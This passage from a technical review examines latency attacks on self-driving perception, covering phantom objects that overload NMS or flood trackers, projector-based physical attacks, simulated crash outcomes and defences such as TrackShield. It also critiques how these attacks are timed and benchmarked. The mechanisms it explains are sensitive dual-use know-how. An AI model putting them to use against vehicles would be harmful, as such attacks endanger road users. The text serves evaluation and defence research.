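Wang and colleagues emphasize the result on PASCAL VOC, where YOLOv5s lost only 4.4 points on clean images, compared with 15.6 and 17.4 under two earlier training defences. The loss was much larger on BDD, the driving dataset, where YOLOv5s lost 16.1 points, almost a third of its clean accuracy, and the earlier defences did about as badly. Losing that much accuracy on every ordinary frame may be acceptable on a device where an attack adds 70 or 390 ms. A loss of this kind is hard to justify as protection against delay for YOLOv8s, which lost 10 to 14 points on clean images to avoid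 a slowdown of at most 4 ms.

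## Should timing stop at the detector or include the tracker?

If the deployed system has a tracker, timing should include it. Many recent detectors have no NMS, so their running time hardly depends on the image. But they can still pass many phantom objects to the tracker, which takes longer the more objects it receives.

### Detectors that do without NMS

Older YOLO models need NMS because of how developers train them. Each annotated object serves as the target for several predictions, so the network learns to return several boxes per car. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *YOLOv10*, avoid this by training two output branches, or heads, on the same network. The one-to-many head learns from several predictions per object, as before, which gives the network plenty of examples. The one-to-one head learns from only the best prediction for each object, so it learns not to produce duplicates.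 Both heads rank predictions with the same formula:

match = *s* · *p*^α · IoU^β

Here *p* is the class score, IoU is the overlap with the annotated box, *s* records whether the prediction's reference point lies inside the object, and α and β are fixed weights. Both heads use the same formula, so the best prediction for one is also the best for the other, and the two heads don't give the network conflicting training signals. After training, the deployed program drops the one-to-many head and reads its boxes from the one-to-one head.

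YOLO26 has the same design. Its default head returns at most 300 detections per image (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*). The model also keeps an optional one-to-many head. This head makes 8,400 predictions, needs NMS and is usually slightly more accurate, so an evaluator has to check which head is running. On devices whose software lacks the sorting operation that the default head needs, the export tool automatically switches to the NMS version. Attacks on NMS could work again there, even though the model is described as needing no NMS.

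RT-DETR, a fast DETR-style detector, has 300 "queries", each of which returns one box and its class scores. During training, the Hungarian matching algorithm pairs each annotated object with one query. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, a deployed DETR doesn't normally run this matching, because a live image has no annotated objects, so an attacker usually can't slow it down. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023), which introduced RT-DETR, included NMS when it averaged the speed of YOLO detectors over COCO images, but an average over clean images doesn't show how long attacked ones take.

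All three detectors compute a fixed number of predictions for every image, either 8,400 or 300, so a phantom object only raises the score of a prediction the network would have computed anyway. Variants that discard queries or change their depth depending on the image may be exceptions.

### How a tracker matches boxes to objects

To give each object an identity that lasts from frame to frame, most trackers in driving systems repeat the same routine:

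1. Predict where each existing track should be now, usually with a Kalman filter, which extrapolates from earlier positions and speeds.
2. Compare every track with every new detection and fill in a table of similarity scores.
3. Choose the best set of pairs from the table.
4. Update the matched tracks, start new tracks from unmatched detections, and keep unmatched tracks for a while as "lost".

With *T* tracks and *D* detections, the table has *T* × *D* entries, and choosing the pairs can take time proportional to the cube of the larger of *T* and *D*.

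Trackers keep lost tracks because real objects disappear briefly. A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van should have the same identity on the other side. In the tests below, ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, kept lost tracks for 30 frames, or one second of video at 30 frames per second, before deleting them. Many trackers require a new object to appear in a few consecutive frames before they accept it, which removes phantoms that appear only once. But a phantom that passes this check can occupy a row of the tracker's table for another second after it vanishes.

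*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large the tracker's workload can get. If the detector returns at most *D* boxes per frame and lost tracks survive for *R* frames, the pool can grow to *R* × *D* tracks, and each frame then needs *R* × *D*² comparisons. With 500 boxes and 30 frames, that is 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million comparisons per frame, even though the detector never returns more than 500 boxes.

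### TrackFlood: a constant detector and a slower tracker

*TrackFlood*, published in September 2026, attacked pipelines with small versions of YOLOv10 and YOLO26 and a large RT-DETR, all running on a Jetson AGX Orin. The test video came from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings. For each detector, the attack used a universal perturbation that creates many phantoms and spreads them across the image, since phantoms close together may collapse into one track. The evaluation used 593 frames that were not used to compute the perturbations.

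Detector time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times the clean time at every perturbation budget. At a budget of 8/255, the combined time for the detector and ByteTrack rose to 1.47 times the clean time for YOLOv10, 1.18 times for YOLO26 and 1.09 times for RT-DETR. No frame missed the 33 ms deadline. A budget of 32/255, which *TrackFlood* treats as a stress test, had a much larger effect. The table gives the results for YOLOv10 with different trackers:

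| Tracker | 8/255: ratio | 99th percentile (ms) | Late frames | 32/255: ratio | 99th percentile (ms) | Late frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.47 | 10 | 0% | 6.90 | 40 | 62% |
| OC-SORT | 2.11 | 26 | 0% | 13.54 | 109 | 100% |
| DeepOCSORT | 2.12 | 25 | 0% | 13.15 | 112 | 100% |
| BoT-SORT, with motion compensation | 1.14 | 43 | 12% | 3.30 | 103 | 100% |
| BoT-SORT, without it | 1.57 | 11 | 0% | 8.21 | 50 | 95% |

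The 13.54-fold slowdown with OC-SORT was the largest in the study. With the same tracker and budget, YOLO26 slowed 5.09-fold and RT-DETR 2.19-fold. YOLO26 had nearly reached its limit, since doubling the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 raised its detections only from 88 to 98 per frame, while YOLOv10's rose from 65 to 238.

These results show that the delay moves to the tracker, though it is modest at the smaller budget. They don't establish whether the attack is stealthy, because *TrackFlood* reports no mAP, recall or tracking accuracy. Many of the phantoms in its example image were chairs and umbrellas, so a driving system that discards irrelevant classes before tracking would remove some of them.

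The ratios also varied between runs. RT-DETR with ByteTrack at 8/255 gave 1.09, 1.22, 1.05 and 1.08 in four sets of measurements, which used different perturbations and partly different frames. On the same 593 frames, one perturbation raised RT-DETR's detections from 22.8 to 36.8 per frame and another to 65.4.

### Why a slow fixed stage shrinks the ratio

In one of those runs, the attack raised tracking time from 3.06 to 6.80 ms with RT-DETR and from 2.26 to 3.60 ms with YOLOv10. End-to-end time rose by almost the same factor for both, 1.22 and 1.24, because RT-DETR takes much longer to process a clean frame. Its extra 3.7 ms is therefore about as large a share of the total as the extra 1.3 ms with YOLOv10.

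The fixed stage can also be inside the tracker. BoT-SORT can correct for camera movement by comparing whole images, which took about 12 to 21 ms in *TrackFlood* regardless of how many objects the detector returned. A paired test fed the same detections to BoT-SORT with and without this step. Without it, the flood of detections raised tracking time from 1.2–1.7 ms to 3.7–4.9 ms, or 3.08-fold on average. With it, the same flood raised tracking time only 1.23-fold, because matching took no less time but was now a small part of a much longer stage.

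In the table, BoT-SORT with motion compensation has the smallest ratio at 8/255, yet it is the slowest tracker and the only one with late frames. The attack didn't cause all of them, since 7% of frames were already late at 4/255, where the total time rose by just 1%. With RT-DETR as the detector, the same tracker missed the deadline on 70% of frames at 4/255 and 85% at 8/255, while the ratio rose from 1.01 to 1.06. An evaluator who reported only "a 6% slowdown" would leave out the 15 additional late frames in every 100.

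### SlowTrack's two averages

Ma and colleagues designed their attack to fill the tracker's pool. Phantom objects appear in one region of the image and then in another, so that each group starts new tracks instead of matching old ones. Each group then reappears shortly before its tracks would expire. The tests covered all 24 combinations of four pipelines, two video datasets and three desktop graphics cards.

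On average, the attack added 453.8 times the clean tracking time and 28.4 times the clean time for the whole pipeline. Ma and colleagues calculate both figures as (attacked − clean) / clean, so the pipeline took 29.4 times as long under attack. The pipeline average is lower because tracking takes only a small share of the time on clean video. One pipeline, FairMOT on driving video, also raises the tracking average. Its increases were 1,573 to 2,648 on the three cards, and without those three results the average is 210.

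The paper also gives attacked times in milliseconds for MOT17, a dataset of street videos for testing trackers. The clean times in this table follow from the attacked times and the rates of increase on an RTX 2080 Ti:

| Pipeline | Increase in tracking time | Increase in total time | Attacked total (ms) | Implied clean total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT with YOLOv5 | 225.5 | 50.9 | 1,082 | 21 |
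| FairMOT | 279.5 | 38.4 | 1,731 | 44 |
| ByteTrack | 168.7 | 9.5 | 621 | 59 |
| BoT-SORT | 59.1 | 25.3 | 4,101 | 156 |

SORT's total time grew by twice as large a factor as BoT-SORT's, but SORT produced its output after 1.1 seconds, while BoT-SORT took 4.1 seconds. Ranking the four trackers by this factor would make SORT look the most vulnerable, even though BoT-SORT took much longer to respond.

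Ma and colleagues also ran two of the attacks on NMS, Overload and Phantom Sponges, through the same pipelines. Overload increased tracking time by a factor of 256.4 on average, and Phantom Sponges by 89.1. If a tracker follows the detector, detector timings therefore understate the effect of these older attacks too.

To test whether such delays could cause crashes, SlowTrack modelled the measured latency and injected it into Baidu's Apollo driving software, running in the LGSVL simulator. The two scenarios were another vehicle changing lanes and vehicles meeting at an intersection with stop signs. The simulated car crashed in about 95% of runs with SlowTrack's delays, about 30% with those of the older attacks, and none without an attack. The paper's introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack, which doesn't match its table. Each combination of pipeline and scenario had only 10 runs. The experiment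 shows that delays of this length are dangerous for that software, but it doesn't test whether the perturbation would still work on a real camera.

*SlowPerception* (2024) carried out the attack in the physical world by projecting patterns into driving scenes. It reports averages of 2.5 seconds of latency and 1,918 tracks. It lists NMS time, tracking time and total time separately, so readers can see where the delay arose.

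### TrackShield's re-measurement

In October 2026, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, re-ran SlowTrack's released code on the Jetson AGX Orin and proposed a defence. (Gu also led the survey and the TrackFlood study, so these three sources aren't independent of one another.) They used the detector YOLOX-S with ByteTrack and allowed at most 500 detections per frame. On one MOT17 video, the attack changed the results as follows:

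| Measure | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with TrackShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracks in the pool | 20.5 | 1,677.7 | 1.8 |
| Average tracking time (ms) | 3.27 | 139.90 | 6.27 |
| 99th percentile of total time (ms) | 41.4 | 190.9 | 48.8 |
| Frames over 50 ms | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |

The whole pipeline took about 4.5 times as long under attack. SlowTrack reported a roughly tenfold increase for ByteTrack on the same dataset, even though the version of the attack that Gu and colleagues ran had no perturbation budget. Their hardware and the detector's input processing were also different, and the path they ran through the released code leaves two of SlowTrack's three loss terms inactive. They repeated the attack on six other videos. It worked on five, but on the sixth the pool grew only 1.2-fold and the total time by 6%.

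The attack also ruined the tracker's output. The usual score is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false boxes + identity switches) / annotated objects

An identity switch occurs when the tracker gives a new identity to an object it was already tracking. On 400 frames with 12,075 annotated boxes, the attack raised the number of missed objects from 3,860 to 8,263, false boxes from 1,175 to 189,508 and identity switches from 89 to 752. MOTA fell from 57.57% to −1,544.08%. It can be negative because the number of false boxes has no limit. If false boxes were not counted, the score under attack would still be only about 25%, because the tracker missed more than two thirds of the real objects.

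The survey by Gu and colleagues gives different figures for the same measurement, a fall in MOTA from 57.19 to 1.08. The TrackShield paper's numbers are better to use because the error counts it lists reproduce its scores exactly. That paper also reports a fall from 56.83 to 1.12 in IDF1, which measures how consistently a tracker keeps identities. The survey's MOTA of 1.08 is suspiciously close to that attacked IDF1 value.

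TrackShield limits how many tracks and detections enter each round of matching. When the tracker's internal counts look abnormal, it also restricts new tracks and deletes existing ones that are young or poorly matched. As the table shows, it restores nearly normal timing. On clean video, it lowers MOTA by 1.06 points and adds about 1 ms per frame.

The defence doesn't restore tracking. It raised MOTA under attack from −1,544% to −0.07%, but a tracker that returns nothing scores 0, and this one missed 12,047 of the 12,075 annotated boxes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that prompt but poor output at least gives other parts of the vehicle a chance to react. That may be right, provided something in the vehicle detects that the tracker is missing almost every object.

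### Where to stop the clock

Timing should stop when the next program can read the tracks. A GPU timer alone can miss the tracker, which ran on the main processor in TrackFlood. The evaluator should also record the detector's time, the tracker's time and the total. If the detector is slow, an attack on the tracker may not show in the total, but the total is still needed because a 453-fold slowdown of a very short stage sounds worse than it is.

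The tracker's time has to include everything between receiving the boxes and releasing the tracks. Some trackers run a second network on every detection to recognize objects by their appearance. When Gu and colleagues added their defence to such a tracker, tracking time under attack fell from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds. About 10.85 seconds of the remaining time came from the appearance network, which processed all the raw detections before the defence could limit them. Timing only the matching step would have left out the appearance network and made the tracker look fast.

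Timing a tracker also requires continuous video. A detector test can alternate clean and attacked frames, but in a tracker, false tracks from an attacked frame would slow the clean frame after it. The evaluator should run whole clips in each condition and start each run with an empty tracker. Each run must be long enough for the pool of tracks to fill. In one test with part of TrackShield switched off, the pool kept growing throughout the measurement, so the average depended on when it stopped.

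If each clip counts as one sample, the evidence is weaker than the number of frames suggests. TrackFlood reports per-clip results for four clips. Even if processing slows down on all four, a sign test gives a *p*-value of (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The result also depends on whether the detector and tracker overlap. Suppose the detector takes 15 ms and an attack raises tracking time from 3 to 12 ms. If the stages run one after the other, each frame takes 27 ms instead of 18. If the detector starts the next frame while the tracker is still working, the system still finishes a frame every 15 ms, though each result arrives 9 ms later. If the attack raises tracking time to 30 ms, the overlapping system finishes a frame only every 30 ms, so throughput halves. *TrackFlood* tested only sequential stages and warns that its ratios are neither an upper nor a lower limit for overlapping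 stages.

Including the tracker makes results harder to compare, since the same detector and perturbation gave ratios from 1.14 to 2.12 depending on the tracker. Timing can stop when the detector outputs its boxes if the goal is to compare detectors alone or if the product has no tracker. But those timings can't show that a vehicle's perception system resists latency attacks.

### Which accuracy score to pair with the time

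mAP scores the boxes that leave the detector, so a test that times the tracker also needs a score for the tracks. MOTA is a good first choice because it penalizes every false box in the output equally, whatever its confidence. In the earlier example, nine correct boxes out of ten objects gave an AP of 0.9, with or without 10,000 low-ranked phantoms. If a tracker output the same boxes, MOTA would fall from 90% to −99,910%.

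The evaluator should report the number of missed objects and false boxes along with MOTA, since a score near zero can mean that the tracker produced a mixture of right and wrong tracks or that it produced none. All three figures should come from the same run as the timings. Gu and colleagues measured time and accuracy separately, with different confidence thresholds, so the two sets of results don't describe exactly the same system.

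MOTA doesn't cover lost tracks, which take time to process but don't appear in the output. In the accuracy test, the attacked tracker returned about 474 false boxes per frame, while the track pool in the timing test held almost 1,700 tracks. The report should therefore include the size of the pool, counting lost tracks, as a measure of the tracker's workload.

An attacker may also find it harder to preserve mAP when the target is a tracker. Low-confidence phantoms are enough to slow NMS, but ByteTrack uses detections below a confidence boundary only to continue existing tracks. That boundary was 0.6 in TrackShield's timing runs. Phantoms that start lasting tracks at that setting would outrank many real objects, so mAP would probably fall too. A lower boundary would weaken this protection. Nobody has yet measured mAP, MOTA and tracking time together on the same attacked video, so it is still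 unknown how much accuracy an effective attack on a tracker can preserve.

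## When does added delay become a failure?

Added delay becomes a failure when a result arrives too late for the rest of the system to use. An attack can slow NMS almost sevenfold without making a frame late. But a detector that takes 50 ms per frame instead of 20 can fall half a second behind its camera within one second. Whether a delay causes a failure depends on how much spare time the system had, how quickly new frames arrive, and what the vehicle does with a late result.

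### How much must one stage slow down?

Suppose a pipeline takes a time *T* on a clean frame, and one stage accounts for a share *f* of that time. If an attack makes this stage *A* times slower, its time rises from *fT* to *AfT*, while the other stages still take (1 − *f*)*T*. The total under attack is

(1 − *f*)*T* + *AfT* = *T*(1 + *f*(*A* − 1))

so the whole pipeline is slower by a factor of 1 + *f*(*A* − 1). It misses a deadline *D* if this total is greater than *D*, which means

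*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

The survey by Gu and colleagues gives this condition for stages that run one after another, assuming the attack changes only one of them. The condition doesn't hold for overlapping stages. The formula implies that tracking took about 6% of the clean time when applied to SlowTrack's two averages.

The timings that Xia and colleagues published for Groundswell on an RTX 3090 make a good worked example. A clean frame took YOLOv5s 15.2 ms, of which NMS took 1.7 ms, so *f* is 0.112. Xia and colleagues adopt a limit of 30 ms for highly automated driving, although how strict a realistic deadline should be is disputed. NMS must then slow down by more than

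1 + (30/15.2 − 1)/0.112 = 9.7 times

The clean frame finishes 14.8 ms before its deadline, so NMS time can grow from 1.7 to 16.5 ms before the frame is late, which matches the earlier answer.

| Attack on YOLOv5s | Recall of original detections | NMS slowdown | Predicted total (ms) | Measured total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundswell, aggressive | 18.1% | 18.1 | 44.2 | 41.4 |
| Groundswell, intermediate | 38.2% | 14.0 | 37.3 | 38.4 |
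| Phantom Sponges, intermediate | 45.6% | 9.9 | 30.4 | 29.3 |
| Groundswell, cautious | 64.3% | 6.8 | 25.1 | 24.0 |

The predictions are within 7% of the measurements, which is close enough to classify the clear cases: the detector misses the deadline under the aggressive attack and meets it under the cautious one. For the intermediate Phantom Sponges attack, the formula predicts a miss by 0.4 ms, but the measured total is 0.7 ms inside the limit. Because these totals summarize many frames, some frames under that attack probably took longer than 30 ms. When the result is this close, individual frame times are needed to determine whether the detector meets the deadline.

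On this card, the attacks that made the detector clearly miss the deadline also made it lose more than 60% of the original detections. That doesn't carry over to other hardware. An RTX 3080 was faster than this card on clean images, at only 10.5 ms per frame, but slower under the cautious attack, which raised its total to 29.3 ms, close to the deadline.

The required slowdown also rises quickly with the deadline. To miss a 100 ms deadline, NMS on the RTX 3090 would have to become 51 times slower, and the strongest attack in the table achieved an 18-fold slowdown. If the highest point on a stage's measured stress curve is below the required slowdown, no perturbation can cause a missed deadline through that stage alone under the test conditions.

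### Counting late frames

An average can't show how many frames were late or by how much. Gu and colleagues recommend several measures from real-time engineering that can. A frame's slack is its deadline minus its finishing time, and its tardiness is how late it is, or zero if it is on time. With a 30 ms limit, a frame that takes 24 ms has 6 ms of slack and no tardiness. One that takes 41.4 ms has a slack of −11.4 ms and a tardiness of 11.4 ms. The deadline-miss rate is the share of frames with negative slack.

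The miss rate doesn't show whether misses are consecutive, which can matter more than how many there are. Suppose 30 of 300 frames are late in a video with 30 frames per second. If every tenth frame is late, the vehicle is never without a timely result for long. If the 30 late frames are consecutive, it has no timely result for a second, during which it travels about 14 metres at 50 km/h. The miss rate is 10% in both cases, so the evaluator should also report the longest run of misses.

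Two more measures describe the effects that remain after an attack. The backlog is the number of unfinished frames when the attack stops, and the recovery time is how long the system then takes to produce results on time again.

Evaluators should compare miss rates with and without an attack by subtracting them rather than dividing them. A well-designed system misses almost no deadlines on clean input, so the ratio is often undefined, as in the TrackShield test by Gu and colleagues, or unstable. If 60 of 600 attacked frames are late and one of 600 clean frames is, the ratio is 60. If a second clean frame is late, perhaps because of an unrelated program, the ratio halves to 30, while the difference only falls from 9.8 to 9.7 percentage points.

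### When frames arrive faster than the system can process them

The deadline formula treats each frame separately, as though the system were idle when the frame arrived. On live video, a slow frame can delay the frames behind it. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 33 ms, and an attack raises the processing time from 20 to 50 ms. If the system handles one frame at a time in order of arrival, the delays add up:

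| Frame | Arrives (ms) | Processing starts (ms) | Finishes (ms) | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33 | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| 3 | 66 | 100 | 150 | 84 |
| 4 | 99 | 150 | 200 | 101 |
| 30 | 957 | 1,450 | 1,500 | 543 |

Each frame has 17 ms more latency than the one before, even though the processing time stays at 50 ms. Even with a 100 ms deadline, for which the formula would predict no misses, the fourth frame is late and so is every attacked frame after it.

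If the attack stops after 30 frames, the next frame arrives at 990 ms, when the system has a backlog of 11 frames: it is working on frame 20 and another ten are waiting. The system clears them by 1,500 ms, and the delay then falls by 13 ms with every clean frame. With a deadline of 33 ms, the first frame to finish on time is frame 70, at 2,300 ms. The recovery time is therefore 1.3 seconds, and the attack on 30 frames makes 69 frames late.

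A system can avoid the backlog by keeping only the newest waiting frame and dropping the rest. In the example, it would then process 20 frames per second and drop about one in three. Latency would stay below 83 ms, because no frame would wait longer than 33 ms before processing began.

Dropping frames can also hide an attack. With a deadline of 100 ms, every processed frame would be on time, so the miss rate among processed frames would be 0% even though a third of the camera's frames produced no result. The evaluator should count dropped frames and frames abandoned after a timeout as misses, or report their rates separately.

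### Closed-loop tests

A test on recorded video is open-loop because the detector's output doesn't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the output controls the car, and the car's movement determines what the camera records next. Only a closed-loop test can show whether a late detection delays braking, causes a collision or has no effect.

Most closed-loop tests use a simulator. A closed-loop test on a real vehicle would require the attacked system to drive the car, so it would need a closed track and a soft obstacle. Published latency attacks on perception have not been tested this way. Gu and colleagues list several experiments that used real vehicles or their computers, but none was a full on-road deployment.

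Simulations suggest that the harm doesn't grow in proportion to the delay. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) delayed data passing between two modules of a simulated driving system. A delay of 20 simulation cycles had no significant effect on the odds of an accident, but a delay of 40 cycles tripled them. Counting only accidents would miss the effect of the shorter delay, because both delays significantly reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle, by 0.95 and 1.27 metres respectively.

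The effect also depends on what happens on the road during the delay. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the Overload team) tested a simulated car at an intersection with traffic lights. The car's detector, Pix2Seq, outputs boxes one after another until it produces an end symbol. The attack suppressed that symbol, which raised the detector's running time from about 0.1 to 3 seconds.

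The car's software partly compensated for the delay. A prediction module estimated each vehicle's current position by moving its old position forward at constant speed. This works well if the other vehicle keeps its speed. If it was travelling at 10 metres per second and braked to a stop within 10 metres, however, after 3 seconds the module would place it 30 metres ahead of its old position, 20 metres beyond where it stopped. The attacker therefore has to choose when to start the delay as well as how long to make it, as Chen and colleagues found. They also disabled emergency collision avoidance in the surrounding vehicles, so their set-up may produce more crashes than traffic in which other drivers react.

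### DetStorm and the role of the fallback

The fallback policy is what a system does when a result is late or missing. It can act on the old result as though it were current, predict the present from it, rely on another sensor, or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Gu and colleagues point out that where a delay might have caused a collision, a safe stop would cause a loss of service instead. An attacker could then strand the vehicle, which is still a successful availability attack.

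In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues show how the same delay can have different outcomes. Their attack, DetStorm, projects patterns onto walls, roads and vehicles to create phantom objects. In a case study, they ran the open-source driving software Autoware in the CARLA simulator, with a stalled vehicle blocking an intersection. Once the delay reached 0.27 seconds, the camera system no longer perceived the stalled vehicle in time.

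In clear weather, the car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, detected the stalled vehicle at the last moment. The car braked at about 8 metres per second squared, almost twice the US highway agency's limit for safe braking, and stopped. In rain, noise prevented the LiDAR from detecting the vehicle, and the car crashed every time. An evaluator who ran only the clear-weather test would have recorded no collisions. Muller and colleagues present the study as a few examples, so 0.27 seconds is a threshold for that scenario, not a general limit.

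They also explain why the threshold varies by using the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the vehicle is approaching it. For a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres away, this is about 2.2 seconds. Even a shorter delay can make a crash unavoidable, because the car also needs room to brake. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop, which leaves about 1.3 seconds for the delay and the system's normal response time combined.

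The projector experiments themselves didn't test whether a car would crash. Muller and colleagues carried out 34 attacks on a real autonomous vehicle in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them in daylight, with a person driving. They then measured the delay by replaying the recordings while the vehicle stood still, which also let them compare different processors:

| Hardware | Clean latency (s) | Average under attack (s) | Maximum under attack (s) |
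|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 | 7.17 | 8.1 |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 6.05 |
| RTX 2080 Ti (in the vehicle) | 0.062 | 1.79 | 3.0 |
| RTX 3070 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.6 |
| RTX 3080 | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.56 |

The paper's headline delay of 8.1 seconds comes from the Jetson Nano. But Muller and colleagues treat any latency above 0.1 seconds as unsafe, and both Jetson boards exceed that even without an attack. The result for the vehicle's own RTX 2080 Ti is more persuasive, because its clean latency was acceptable and its average under attack was far above the 0.27 seconds in the case study. On the two newer cards, the average under attack was below 0.27 seconds and only the slowest results exceeded it. The clean figures come from a public driving dataset rather than the streets used for the attack figures, so the ratios between the two are approximate.

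The delay rose sharply only when the surroundings let the attacker project patterns onto more than about 60% of the camera's view, and the patterns slowed only the detector they were made for.

### SlowPerception's 97%

*SlowPerception* used a $500 projector in two parking-lot scenarios, a U-turn and a left turn, and measured total latencies between 0.8 and 5.7 seconds. About 99% of the average latency came from the tracker. As in the SlowTrack study, the closed-loop test injected the measured delay into the driving software rather than putting the projected patterns into the simulator. The injected delay was about 0.9 seconds, the average for OC-SORT, which was the fastest of the three trackers under attack.

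The test covered two scenarios, with ten runs of each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. When another vehicle merged into the car's lane, the car crashed in 80% of runs at 25 miles per hour and in every run at the two higher speeds. In every run with a stop sign, the car failed to obey it. The reported 97% is the average over both scenarios. Gu and colleagues call it a collision rate in their survey, but the stop-sign runs counted traffic violations, and the collision rate in the lane-change runs was 93%.

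Older attacks adapted for the projector delayed the system by roughly 0.3 seconds or less. Phantom Sponges caused no failures, and SlowTrack caused only two, both at the stop sign at 35 miles per hour. The SlowTrack paper had reported crashes in about 95% of simulated runs, but with the much longer delays of a purely digital attack. A crash rate is therefore a poor measure of an attack unless the delay used to produce it is realistic.

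A test that only injects a delay also leaves out the phantom objects that cause it. *SlowPerception* notes that phantoms in the tracker's output may make a vehicle stop before it crashes. Its attack is designed to prevent this by keeping most false tracks out of the output. In one test, the tracker returned an average of 3.9 tracks, compared with 13.2 under SlowTrack's strategy. Even a few phantoms might make the car brake, so a closed-loop test should feed the attacked images through the whole system where possible.

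### CP-FREEZER and the choice of threshold

*CP-FREEZER* describes an attack on cooperative perception, in which vehicles exchange sensor data by radio to detect objects that one of them can't see. The attacker controls one vehicle, knows the victim's model and sends the victim manipulated LiDAR features. These create at most thousands of extra box proposals, and often only hundreds, but that is enough to overload NMS.

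Wang and colleagues report a latency increase of over 90 times, more than 3 seconds per frame and a success rate of 100% on a real vehicle testbed. They loaded a public dataset onto the vehicle's computer to imitate its sensors and radio messages, so no car reacted to the delay. An attack counted as successful on a frame if latency exceeded 1.5 seconds, a figure they take from research on time to collision. The results varied widely between four perception algorithms and between the vehicle's own graphics card, an RTX 2080 Super, and a faster RTX 4090:

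| Algorithm | 2080 Super: average (s) | Increase (× clean) | Over 1.5 s | 4090: average (s) | Increase (× clean) | Over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 2.98 | 89.4 | 99.6% | 1.29 | 81.1 | 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 4.08 | 91.3 | 100% | 1.73 | 86.9 | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 1.01 | 22.8 | 15.3% | 0.48 | 23.5 | 0% |
| Where2comm | 2.25 | 46.5 | 96.9% | 1.04 | 48.3 | 0.6% |

Only CoAlign on the vehicle's own card matches all three headline figures. A slowdown factor can't replace a deadline test. The attack increased AttFusion's latency by similar factors on both cards, but the success rate fell from 99.6% on the slower card to 1.1% on the faster one, because the faster card processed most frames in just under the 1.5-second threshold. With a one-second threshold, the two success rates would have been much closer. Wang and colleagues also plot the success rate for thresholds from 0 to 3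 seconds, so readers can apply the limit that suits their own system.

The software already limited NMS to 1,000 proposals by default. NMS would take only a few milliseconds to process 1,000 candidates on a camera-based YOLO detector, but here it compares rotated three-dimensional boxes, which probably takes much longer. Lowering the cap reduced the delay, but latency was still up to 20 times higher than normal. A cap prevents missed deadlines only if the system can process the maximum number of proposals in the time available.

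The attack wasn't stealthy, since mAP fell to 0 for all four algorithms. Wang and colleagues then added ROBOSAC, a defence that looks for malicious vehicles by running the perception pipeline repeatedly on different groups of messages. It restored mAP to between 0.71 and 0.77, so the defence worked if judged by mAP alone. But every repetition was slow too, and AttFusion's latency increase on the RTX 4090 grew almost tenfold, from 81 to 778 times the clean value.

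## Would existing benchmarks expose the attack?

Existing benchmarks, as people run them today, probably wouldn't expose the attack. Robustness benchmarks run the detector on attacked images without timing it, and speed benchmarks time it only on clean images. Streaming AP combines accuracy and delay in one score and could reveal many latency attacks, though no published study seems to have used it for that. Gu and colleagues list standardized evaluation among the field's open challenges.

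### Robustness benchmarks have no clock

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 48 detectors against 23 physical attacks, which change how a vehicle, person or traffic sign looks. They imported the attack patterns into the CARLA simulator to film the same object from the same position and in the same light, with and without the attack. They ran more than 8,000 evaluations, using mAP, mean average recall (mAR) and an attack success rate, defined here as the relative loss in one of those accuracy scores. They favour mAR for physical attacks. Recall ignores phantom objects, so this choice makes the benchmark even less sensitive to them.

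The success rate is almost useless for measuring slowdown. In tests by Wang and colleagues, who developed the Underload defence, Overload scored 0.94 by this measure against YOLOv5s and 0.91 against YOLOv8s on PASCAL VOC, but it substantially slowed only YOLOv5s. *PADetBench* would still score the two detectors as about equally vulnerable.

*PADetBench* would need few changes to expose the attack. It already includes clean, attacked and random-noise versions of its scenes, which are the controls a timing test needs. Its detectors include YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and several DETR-style models, so an evaluator could compare designs with and without NMS by counting candidates. The evaluator would also have to add a latency attack, because measuring the delay from attacks designed to cause mispredictions would reveal little about the worst delay. Unlike most robustness tests, *EVADE* does re-evaluate published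 latency attacks.

### Speed tables that leave out NMS

Papers on new detectors usually include a table of accuracy and speed. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* reports that the speeds in YOLO papers typically excluded NMS. The criticism was fair, although it also favored the paper's own detector, RT-DETR, which doesn't use NMS.

The team built its own speed test using COCO's validation images. It added TensorRT's NMS plugin to each YOLO model, ran the models on an NVIDIA T4 and averaged the time over the images, leaving out input, output and memory copying. It also measured how the two NMS thresholds affect YOLOv8:

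| Confidence threshold | IoU threshold | AP (%) | Main NMS step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 52.6 | 2.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 52.9 | 2.36 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 52.8 | 2.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 52.4 | 1.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 51.2 | 1.06 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 cut the time by 55% and lowered AP by 1.7 points. Changing the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 added only about 10% to the time. This fits the earlier finding that the number of candidates entering NMS matters more than the number of boxes leaving it. A developer can therefore make a detector look faster or more accurate by choosing the confidence threshold, so the speed and accuracy in a table should be measured at the same setting.

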